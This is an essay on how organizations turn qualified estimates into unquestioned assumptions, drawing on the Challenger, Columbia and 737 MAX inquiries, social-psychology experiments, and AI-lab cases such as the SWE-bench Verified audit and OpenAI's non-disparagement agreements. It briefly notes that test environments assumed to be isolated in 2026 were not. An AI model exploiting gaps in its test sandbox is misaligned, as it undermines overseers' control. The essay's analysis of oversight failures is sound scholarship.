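A company's staff may plan around a date for years without ever seeing the estimate behind it. AI companies rarely release the internal records that would show how this happens, but accident inquiries have obtained memos, briefing charts and testimony from engineering organizations. This evidence shows how people at NASA and Boeing came to treat doubtful assumptions as settled.

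### How a claim loses its evidence

Suppose an analyst at a laboratory spends two months estimating how long alignment will take. In a 30-page memo, she gives a range of 2 to 11 years and concludes, "Four years might be enough if today's methods keep working on larger models." Her manager summarizes the memo for the directors as "Estimated time: four years."

March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, call what the manager did "uncertainty absorption", which means drawing a conclusion from evidence and then passing on the conclusion without the evidence. The directors can't check the figure, so they have to judge it by how much they trust the manager. Every large organization needs summaries like this, because directors can't read every memo. But these directors no longer know whether the analyst's range was 2 to 11 years or 3 to 5.

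The sentence can also change as people repeat it. In the 1970s Bruno Latour spent two years observing biologists at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) sorted the scientists' statements into five types by how heavily the speaker qualified them. The analyst's sentence could pass through all five types.

| Type | Description | The invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
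| 1 | Speculation | "Four years might be enough if today's methods keep working." |
| 2 | A claim with a comment on the evidence | "Early results suggest that four years will be enough." |
| 3 | A claim with a source, or an appeal to general opinion | "The planning group estimated that alignment will take four years." |
| 4 | A plain assertion | "Alignment will take four years." |
| 5 | Something so familiar that nobody says it | Every computing contract ends in year four, and no one mentions why. |

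Type 5 statements usually came up only when a newcomer needed an explanation. One scientist was arguing about how rats behaved in "the grid test" when a visitor from another field asked what that was. He explained it in textbook terms, then went back to his argument. The scientists tolerated a few such questions but thought it socially inept to keep asking about things everybody knew. A new employee, the person most likely to ask where the four-year date came from, would soon learn to stop asking.

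A claim can also move back down the scale, as when a reviewer calls it premature. Latour and Woolgar warn that wording is an imperfect guide to how firmly people hold a claim, because adding a reference can make the claim look either better supported or more open to dispute. They also found that, of 53 later papers that cited one of the laboratory's papers, 31 used its conclusion as a fact and one raised doubts.

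That is efficient if the conclusion is sound. In the laboratory, a claim often lost its qualifiers because other scientists had obtained the same result, but a planning date can lose them without anyone learning anything new. Directors who received only a summary can still ask for the memo, but once the date has become a type 5 statement, it may not occur to anyone that a memo exists.

### The O-rings on Challenger

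On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, with the second as a backup for the first.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had come to treat burned O-rings as an acceptable risk. The original design did not allow for any burning. Each mission had to pass a flight readiness review, and treating the risk as acceptable let managers approve the next launch while engineers kept looking for a remedy.

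A test in 1977, four years before the shuttle first flew, gave the first warning by showing that pressure opened the joint instead of closing it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal, and they reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup, less than a week before the next launch. Several of the managers involved still expected the second ring to work in all but the worst cases.

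After a flight in February 1984 damaged the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in a related joint and began to damage the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only if the first ring sealed, and this one never had. He and his colleagues blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure, and kept the design.

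Mulloy responded to the damage by imposing a launch constraint, a formal notice that the problem had to be resolved or explained before the shuttle could fly. He then waived it for flight after flight. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's records listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

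NASA's briefings show uncertainty absorption. After a flight in January 1985 with the joints at 53°F, the coldest until then, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis with a warning about low temperatures. By the top level of review, the analysis had become a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and didn't mention temperature. The redundancy was the backup that NASA had officially stopped relying on two years earlier.

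The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that it was too cold to fly, and their managers overruled them. The participants compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no pattern. Including the undamaged flights makes the pattern clear, since damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. The officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still objected. The commission that investigated the accident thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

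### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

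The engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at the manufacturer put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 10,000 and those at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, while NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. For the boosters, past experience supported the higher estimates of failure, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

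Before Challenger, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. That record did little to rule out a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, because at that risk a run of 24 safe flights would still happen about 79% of the time. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

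Feynman also described how managers redefined failure. In one flight review, they noted that gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which one had failed in a test, and said this gave them "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam of a new bridge. The bridge was not supposed to crack, so the crack shows the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. NASA treated cracks in the engines' turbine blades similarly. It let the engines run up to the time at which inspectors had already found cracks, and counted only a completely broken blade as a failure.

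Richard Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or might have sincerely believed their own safety estimate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, argues that they believed it. She describes a "normalization of deviance", in which people repeatedly accept results that depart from the design until those results seem normal. After a flight with a damaged O-ring, the next flight often had less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They saw the worst damage as freak events, and the more common damage seemed to confirm that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

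Feynman compared the launch decisions to Russian roulette. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers had analyzed the damage and not simply trusted to luck. She is probably right about their motives, but part of their confidence came from earlier safe landings, which Feynman rightly considered poor evidence about a process nobody understood.

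Vaughan and Feynman also differ on how widespread the problem was. Vaughan attributes it to features of NASA as a whole, including schedule pressure and reviewers who depended on the project's own analysis. Feynman found that the group responsible for the shuttle's flight software had kept its standards. A separate team looked for faults in each program as a customer would, and everyone took errors found late very seriously. These programmers worked for the same agency, whose managers had suggested cutting their expensive tests, so pressure from above does not fully explain what happened to the O-rings.

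### Foam on Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken the heat shield on the left wing. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam like this. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem to fix before the next flight.

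This classification let managers keep flying the shuttle. In October 2002 a large piece of foam had come off the same part of the tank and struck the shuttle Atlantis during launch. Managers decided to continue flights, partly because they wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board also blamed NASA's habit of treating the shuttle as operational when it was still experimental. Recurring damage that would usually be a maintenance problem on an airliner may be a sign of a design flaw in an experimental vehicle.

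While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of foam striking the shuttle wanted images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. A slide for managers had a heading suggesting that the test data were reassuring. Near the bottom, it noted that the piece of foam was far outside the range of the tests. The piece was about 640 times the volume of those tested. Without the images, the engineers could not prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that they should not have had to, because managers should have been required to prove it was safe.

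A few days after the accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and said it was an unlikely cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Investigators later fired a similar piece at a wing panel and knocked a hole in it.

After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, set up new systems for tracking problems and brought astronauts into launch decisions, but these changes did not teach the organization to notice a similar assumption later. Vaughan reports that safety offices still got their money from the programs they oversaw, and that later budget cuts undid other improvements. CAIB found that by 2003 NASA had again slipped into a "pattern of acceptance" without enough engineering evidence to support it.

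### Four seconds in a 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

When Boeing assessed the danger of such a malfunction, it assumed that pilots would recognize and start to correct it within about four seconds. Assuming a quick response made the hazard look milder, which helped justify letting the system rely on a single sensor. The assumption also suited Boeing's aim of selling the plane without requiring airlines to retrain pilots in simulators. But Indonesia's accident investigators found in 2019 that the company's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines, although they turned out to be wrong.

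Boeing had evidence against the figure years before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. The House transportation committee, which reported on the crashes in 2020, found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

Further tests of how pilots responded did not correct the assumption, because Boeing simulated a simpler emergency than a real failure would cause. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In a real failure, pilots would also face a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

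After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing and the FAA did not fully reconsider the assumption that pilots would respond in time. They reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure while Boeing worked on new software, and the planes kept flying. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Officials expected the reminder to keep the risk acceptable until the new software was ready.

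NASA's managers became confident after repeated safe flights. The 737 MAX had no such history, and its designers took the four-second assumption from regulatory guidance that engineers were used to applying. An assumption can therefore be a type 5 statement on the first day of a project, if the people starting the project have used that assumption throughout their careers.

### A test of coding ability

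AI researchers have recently had to give up a shared assumption about one of their benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. For each problem, a model proposes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after paying programmers to screen an older collection for unfair tests and vague instructions. Developers then used the percentage of problems solved to compare their models' coding ability.

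On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Because the flawed tests lower scores while the exposure in training raises them, nobody could correct a score by adding or subtracting a few points.

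The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones on which models did badly. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, which is still enough to matter when companies advertise differences of one or two points.

The assumption probably lasted because the benchmark had already been checked once, as the word "Verified" in its name indicated. Companies could report "80% on SWE-bench Verified" in a product announcement without explaining what the screeners had looked for or missed. The flawed tests were also hard to notice from the scores alone, because a correct solution rejected by a flawed test was scored the same as a wrong one. Companies also had a reason to keep using the benchmark, since switching to a new one would have made their results hard to compare with those of earlier models.

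In this case, one of the organizations that had relied on the benchmark reopened the question without a disaster prompting it. It read the failed problems one by one and published what it found. In 2026, several developers also found that test environments they had assumed to be isolated were not.

### Assumptions worth leaving alone

Accident inquiries examine organizations that failed, so they cannot show how often a fixed assumption leads to failure. The Columbia board's figures suggest that this is rare. NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and more than a third of the waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. Almost none of those parts ever caused an accident. To learn which waivers were dangerous, a researcher would have to compare the O-rings with the many parts that worked, which the inquiries did not do.

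Investigators also know which warning mattered. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. Ray's 1977 objections are easy to find in a report about O-rings, but at the time they were one set of memos among a great many about other parts. Still, the managers could have stopped flying without knowing what would happen in January, because they knew in 1985 that a ring had burned far more deeply than they had thought possible.

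Organizations have good reason to leave most assumptions alone. The shuttle's boosters were based on those of the Titan rocket, whose makers had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure. Reopening the joint design before every launch would have been expensive and probably taught them nothing. A laboratory that debated its four-year date every week would get little research done, and people who disliked the plan for other reasons would use the debate to delay it. Members who have jointly committed themselves to a plan also have some obligation to each other to stick to it.

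Deciding in advance what would reopen an assumption is a reasonable compromise. NASA's launch constraint was meant to work this way, but the manager who imposed it could waive it, and he was responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly. The software group assigned people who had not written the program to find its faults. The invented laboratory could print the analyst's range of 2 to 11 years beside the four-year date, list the experimental results that would make the date untenable, and ask someone outside the project to judge whether those results have arrived.

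## Experiments and text studies on how assumptions become beliefs

Accident investigators can show that managers came to trust an assumption but have trouble showing why, because nobody can rerun the shuttle program with one thing changed. Experimenters can randomly assign people to defend a claim, hear it several times or discuss it in a group, and then compare their beliefs with other people's. Other researchers follow a claim from one text to the next and note where its qualifications disappear. Almost all of this work concerns trivia, invented people, court cases or medicine, so applying it to a laboratory's four-year date takes some guesswork.

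### Arguing for a position

Gilbert and Pilchman suspected that people with no view of their own come to hold their group's view once they have undertaken to express it. The psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes had already tested something similar in 1978. They had students read about a man whose behavior could look good or bad, for example adventurous or reckless. The students then described him, without naming him, to a listener who supposedly had to identify him.

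Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll report in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (2005) that students who read a text about a man wrote kinder descriptions of him for a listener who liked him. The students later remembered the text as closer to their own description than it was, even when nobody asked them about it for two weeks. Psychologists call this effect "saying is believing". Students who expected to write a description but never did so did not show this bias.

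Echterhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 65 students in Cologne, but told each student afterwards whether the listener had identified the man. Two coders rated how favorably the students remembered him, from −5 to +5. Among students told that the listener had succeeded, the average was 0.84 if the listener liked the man and −0.63 if the listener disliked him, a large difference. Among those told that the listener had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, too close to tell apart. In another experiment, students' memories shifted toward the opinion of a listener from their own group but not toward an outsider's.

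Speaking therefore seems to change the speaker's memory mainly when a trusted audience accepts the message. A researcher who presents the four-year plan to enthusiastic colleagues might later remember the pilot results as more encouraging than they were. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, found that speakers also adapted to a large audience's opinion when they saw the audience as a unit and trusted its judgment.

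Several other teams have replicated the basic effect, but its size and duration are uncertain. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, had 151 students describe the same man to two listeners, one who liked him and one who didn't. The students' memories leaned toward whichever listener had supposedly identified him, but the difference was less than half as large as in Cologne. When 109 of the students tried to recall the text again a week later, the difference had disappeared. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, reported the effect among 70 students in China. Their result is much stronger than the others, so it is hard to rely on until someone repeats it with a larger sample.

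These experiments measured memories of a stranger, whereas a laboratory's planners have to judge what is true or likely. Debating tournaments are a closer comparison, because debaters must defend a side they are assigned at random. They adopt that side as a premise for the next hour, knowing that the evidence played no part in the assignment. In Cohen's terms, they accept it, as the lawyer in his example accepts that a client is not guilty.

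Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the topic and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then estimated how likely it was that factual statements helpful to one side or the other were true. Before a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was about how many British survey respondents saw more disadvantages than advantages in the border-free Schengen area. The researchers paid the debaters for accurate estimates.

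Debaters defending a motion gave the statements that favored it an average probability 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win most of the other debates on the same topic, whose outcomes their own skill could not affect. The researchers found no reliable difference in how the two sides divided money between charities before the debates.

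Listening to the other side for an hour did not clearly reduce these gaps, though the debaters learned new arguments from it. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either, which suggests that the debaters believed their answers. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as just after the debates. More experienced debaters showed about half the effect on factual beliefs, but they were just as biased about which side would win.

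So a premise that people accept for a purpose can begin to turn into a belief within 15 minutes, though the shift is small. The 7.2 points are the gap between people on opposite sides, and each side moved by roughly half that. A similar shift would raise a researcher's estimate for the four-year date from 40% to about 44% after her manager asked her to defend it. Nobody knows how her estimate would change if she defended the date every week for a year.

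The effect was also only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that those experiments used unusually divisive topics or that journals mostly published the strong results. In one of those experiments, from 1995, 94 people took opposing sides in a fictitious lawsuit and predicted what a judge would award. Opponents' predictions were much further apart when they learned their side before reading the case than when they learned it afterwards. In a 2019 replication, the effects were about half as large. A laboratory could easily apply this by having researchers write down how long they expect the work to take before telling them which plan they will have to defend.

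### Hearing the date again

Most employees never present the plan to anyone, but they hear its date in meetings and read it on slides. Psychologists have studied the effect of such repetition since the 1970s. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment in which people judged the truth of statements, such as the false claim that divorce occurs only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later they judged more statements, some of them repeats. They rated the repeated statements, true or false, as more valid than the new ones.

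In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated truer than a randomly chosen new one roughly 60% of the time.

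The effect can last for weeks. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, a preregistered study, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. Repeated statements got higher truth ratings than new ones every time, averaging 4.52 against 4.14 overall. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times. The ratings kept rising, but the largest increase came at the second encounter. A new employee may therefore be most affected in the first few days.

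Knowing a subject only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* is the title and main result of a 2024 study. Employees who doubt the date may likewise find it a little more plausible each time they hear it. But most of these experiments used statements that participants knew little about, and Ye and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible ones. A researcher with strong evidence against the date can judge it by that evidence as well as by how familiar it sounds.

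Ye and colleagues found that repeating a claim raised its truth rating by only 0.10 standard deviations if people had to judge whether it was true when they first met it, compared with 0.47 if they had simply read or heard it. A laboratory could therefore ask new employees for their own estimate when it first shows them the date. Some of the studies suggest that this protection fades after about two days, so asking once may not be enough.

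Labels can also help. When a claim was first introduced with a phrase such as "it is unlikely that", people later rated the repeated claim as *less* true than new ones, though this result is based on only seven measurements. "We assume for planning purposes" doesn't tell the listener whether a claim is likely, and the experiments don't show whether this label would keep repetition from making the claim seem truer.

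### What a meeting leaves out

Discussion can fail to correct these errors even though somebody usually knows a reason for doubt, because a fact everyone knows is more likely to come up than a fact only one person knows. Suppose all five researchers have read the same encouraging pilot result, and each also knows of one problem that the others haven't heard about. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, the pilot result will come up 83% of the time, but each problem only 30% of the time. The five may leave the meeting more confident in the date, although together they knew enough to reject it.

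Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In the original experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, groups of four students chose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter did.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, with 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups mentioned more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the information only one member had.

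Most of the participants were strangers, they had only an hour, and the experimenters had fixed the answer in advance. Colleagues who work together for years have more chances to learn what the others know but also more reasons to keep quiet, so it is hard to say whether a real laboratory would do better or worse.

One common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in 2001 with groups discussing compensation in a personal injury case. In some groups, one member argued for a minority position out of apparent conviction. In others, the experimenters had openly asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more original ideas, while the role-play tended to make them think of more support for what they already believed.

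Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues got a similar result in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who made a business decision in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favor. Real disagreement among the members reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did. A laboratory that wants its four-year date examined would therefore do better to invite the member who gives it a 10% chance than to ask a believer to argue against it. If nobody doubts the date, an appointed critic is still worth trying, and the debating experiments suggest that the critic may come to believe some of her own arguments.

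### Qualifications that disappear in writing

Documents outlast meetings, and people who write new ones often rely on earlier ones without checking the evidence. In a 2009 study, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how this affected the claim that beta-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and injures the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. He collected 242 papers that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

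Early experiments gave conflicting results, but 94% of the citations to them went to papers that supported the claim. Many later papers repeated the claim without new data. Some cited an earlier paper's hypothesis as a finding, so it came to be treated as fact through citation alone. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful applications for government research grants. But he studied only one claim, so his results don't show how often this happens.

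It does show that uncertainty absorption, in which people receive a conclusion without the evidence for it, can happen without a manager. It can happen through any planning document that cites last year's plan for the four-year date. Unlike most scientific papers, internal plans may have no outside reader who could look up the original.

Much of the exaggeration in public accounts of research comes from the institutions that did the research. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 health-related press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. A third of the releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did. When a release exaggerated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

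These figures don't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, since a scientist might have made the same bold claim directly to a reporter. Rachel Adams and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial, published in 2019, in which they edited 312 press releases before British press offices sent them out. When the researchers had matched a release's wording to the strength of its evidence, 56% of news headlines also matched the evidence, compared with 52% otherwise. The difference was small partly because press officers didn't always keep the edits. The more careful releases got as much coverage as the others.

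That last result suggests that a laboratory can write "our goal is" without losing publicity. Reporters may still drop the phrase, as the headlines about OpenAI's automated researcher show.

More and more readers also get their information from AI summaries. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. A typical error was changing "the treatment was effective in this trial" to "the treatment is effective". Three of the models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of their summaries, and the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the figures may no longer apply. The researchers also did not test whether models turn goals into forecasts.

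### From a planning premise to a public forecast

These studies cover different steps by which a team's planning premise could become a forecast that the public believes.

| Step | Closest evidence | What nobody in these studies tested |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher defends the date and comes to find it more likely. | Field experiments by Schwardmann and colleagues | Months of advocacy for one's own project |
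| Colleagues hear the date repeatedly, and it starts to seem true. | The 182 studies that Ye and colleagues combined | Repeating a claim together with the words "we assume" |
| Reasons for doubt don't come up in meetings. | Hidden-profile experiments | Teams that have worked together for years |
| Later documents cite the date as a finding. | Greenberg's study of one medical claim | Company planning documents |
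| Reporters adopt the announcement's wording. | Sumner's comparison and a randomized trial | Announcements of goals and dates |
| Readers take the date as a forecast. | None | The whole step |

Each of the first five steps is plausible, but their effects need not add up. If defending the date has already convinced an employee, hearing it again may not strengthen her belief much. A single skeptical editor could also restore a qualification that everyone before her had dropped.

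None of these researchers used statements by AI developers. Testing the last step would be fairly cheap, however. An experimenter could write a short announcement from a fictitious laboratory and show each reader one of three versions, chosen at random:

- "Our goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2030."
- "For planning purposes, we assume that we will have an automated AI researcher by March 2030."
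- "We expect to have an automated AI researcher by March 2030."

A fourth group would read the announcement without a date. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the laboratory will have such a system by March 2030, and the chance its leaders would privately assign to that outcome. The second estimate better measures how readers understood the sentence, because a reader can understand a forecast without believing it.

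If all three versions produced the same estimate of the leaders' private view, readers would be ignoring the difference between a goal, an assumption and a forecast. Readers of the goal could reasonably give higher estimates than the group that saw no date, since laboratories seldom announce goals they consider hopeless. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the experimenter would need about 400 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions.

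The experimenter could also ask half the readers to explain the announcement to a friend, and question everyone again two weeks later. Some readers might understand the sentence correctly on the first day but later remember "March 2030" and forget whether it was a goal, an assumption or a forecast. If this happened more often among those who had explained it to a friend, passing the date on would be one cause of the forgetting.

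## Staff who disagree with the company's position

The researcher who gives the four-year plan a 10% chance of succeeding may be the most useful person at its review meetings, since sincere dissent seems to improve a group's thinking more than an appointed critic does. But she has reasons to keep quiet, because her colleagues are counting on her, her manager likes the plan, and much of her pay may be in company shares. Some employees of AI laboratories have spoken up anyway, in open letters, resignation posts and replies to colleagues. Outsiders have little other evidence of what staff think of their employers' plans.

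### What a dissenter owes her colleagues

On Gilbert's theory, the researcher may voice her doubts as her own, but her colleagues can rebuke her if she contradicts the plan in the team's name. The rebuke would be fair because she broke their joint commitment, even if she were the only member who was right about the date.

The commitment may also affect what a researcher lets herself think. Line Edslev Andersen (2017), in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, quotes Gilbert's remark that it can inhibit a member "from pursuing spontaneous doubt about the group view". A researcher who sees a disappointing result might then never run the follow-up experiment.

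It is less clear what an engineer owes if he joined a year later and learned the date from a slide. By taking the job he agreed to do the work his managers assign, and on Tuomela's account the plan's premises are now his group's view. But an employment contract does not normally commit him to an opinion about how long alignment will take, and nobody asked him for one. He seems to owe the laboratory his work, and an accurate account of its position when he speaks for it, but not support for the date itself. He may come to owe that support if he presents the slide to visitors for a year without expressing doubt, because his colleagues can then reasonably think he has joined them in accepting the date.

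The engineer may even find the arrangement convenient. Andersen discusses the philosopher Kristina Rolin's argument that people commit jointly to background assumptions so that those who can't defend an assumption themselves can still rely on it responsibly. The experts then have to defend it if someone challenges it. Andersen doubts that a whole scientific community would do this, because it is unclear how its members would choose the assumptions. In a laboratory, managers can choose them, so Andersen's objection is weaker there. But the engineer's reliance is responsible only as long as someone can still explain the basis for the four-year figure.

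Gilbert does not count the obligations of a joint commitment as moral ones. In her view they exist even if the members have agreed to do something wrong, and moral reasons can then outweigh them. An employee who learns that a model is dangerous might therefore have an obligation to her colleagues to stay silent and still be right to speak out.

The conflict may be sharper for researchers. *Scientific community a moral dimension* (2017) argues that scientists' responsibilities to one another as inquirers can be moral obligations. Andersen makes the related point, without relying on morality, that scientists also share norms of good research, such as telling colleagues about evidence against a shared view. If these norms are joint commitments too, a researcher with such evidence has to break either the norm of candor or her commitment to the company's position, and Gilbert's theory does not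 explain why she would break the norm of candor. A laboratory could remove the difficulty by telling staff in advance that reporting evidence takes priority over supporting the plan.

### Why outsiders find it easier

Gilbert argued in 2000 that outsiders play a central part in scientific change because they have made few or none of a community's joint commitments. Andersen proposed a simpler explanation. She thinks specialists learn during their training to see a problem in certain ways, so someone with other training has an advantage if the solution requires a new approach. Aarhus University's *Line Edslev Andersen responds to Margaret Gilbert's comment* summarizes her example, the Four Color Problem, which asks whether four colors are always enough to color a map so that no neighboring regions match. Wolfgang Haken and Kenneth Appel solved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Haken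 came from topology, while most specialists on the problem worked in a different branch of mathematics.

Gilbert replied that if two people can form a collective belief just by agreeing about the weather, scientists must form them whenever they talk about their work. Andersen accepted this for small groups but not for whole communities. The best candidate she could find for a community's collective belief was a 1994 conference on ulcers, where 22 researchers gave presentations and a panel of 14 experts then wrote a consensus statement. The panel called the statement a "snapshot in time", which made it easier to abandon later.

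Her main objection is that the effect of a commitment would be hard to detect, because scientists dislike evidence against a view that much of their work relies on, whether or not they have committed themselves to it. She allows that commitments may slow down smaller groups, such as research teams, though she and Hanne Andersen have argued that these commitments dissolve rather easily when circumstances change.

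The two explanations lead to different advice for a laboratory that wants its assumptions questioned. If training matters, the laboratory should ask people from other fields, including any it already employs. If commitment matters, a former employee should be freer to criticize the day after she leaves, although her training has not changed. Many people say things publicly for the first time when they resign, which fits Gilbert's explanation. But resigning also removes the fear of dismissal, and some people resign because they have already changed their minds, so these cases cannot show how much the commitment itself had held anyone back.

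### Disagree and commit

Amazon has a management rule that employees who lose an argument should "disagree and commit". In his letter to shareholders for 2016, Jeff Bezos, then the company's chief executive, described using it. He told a team that he doubted a proposed television show would be interesting enough and that he disliked the business terms. The team disagreed and wanted to go ahead. Bezos wrote back that he disagreed and committed, and that he hoped the show would be a great success.

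This is acceptance without belief, since Bezos kept his own opinion of the show but agreed to act on the team's. The rule requires more honesty than Roz showed in her exchange with Mark about defensive war. She hid her pacifism to avoid an argument, whereas an employee has to object before she commits, so everyone knows her view.

It suits decisions better than claims about facts. A team's enthusiasm can help a television show succeed, and a bad show costs only money, but enthusiasm doesn't make alignment any easier. The researcher at 10% can commit to carrying out the experiments in the four-year plan well, but her manager should not ask her to tell a regulator that four years is enough.

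The slogan also leaves open what she should do when new evidence arrives after the decision. A manager could use the slogan to end the argument for good, which would help entrench a working assumption.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

In a series of posts in May 2024, Jan Leike explained why he was leaving OpenAI, which was closing the alignment team he had led. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about their priorities, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The last point agrees with what Kahn's anonymous sources said about the 20% pledge, though they and Leike may have been describing the same refusals. Leike did not write that alignment had turned out to be harder than he thought, so his departure is evidence about OpenAI's priorities but little evidence about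 the four-year date.

The same week, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign. After the press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms.

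These agreements took away the freedom that Gilbert thinks outsiders have. They also made other former employees' silence, and even their praise, almost worthless as evidence, because readers could not tell who had signed.

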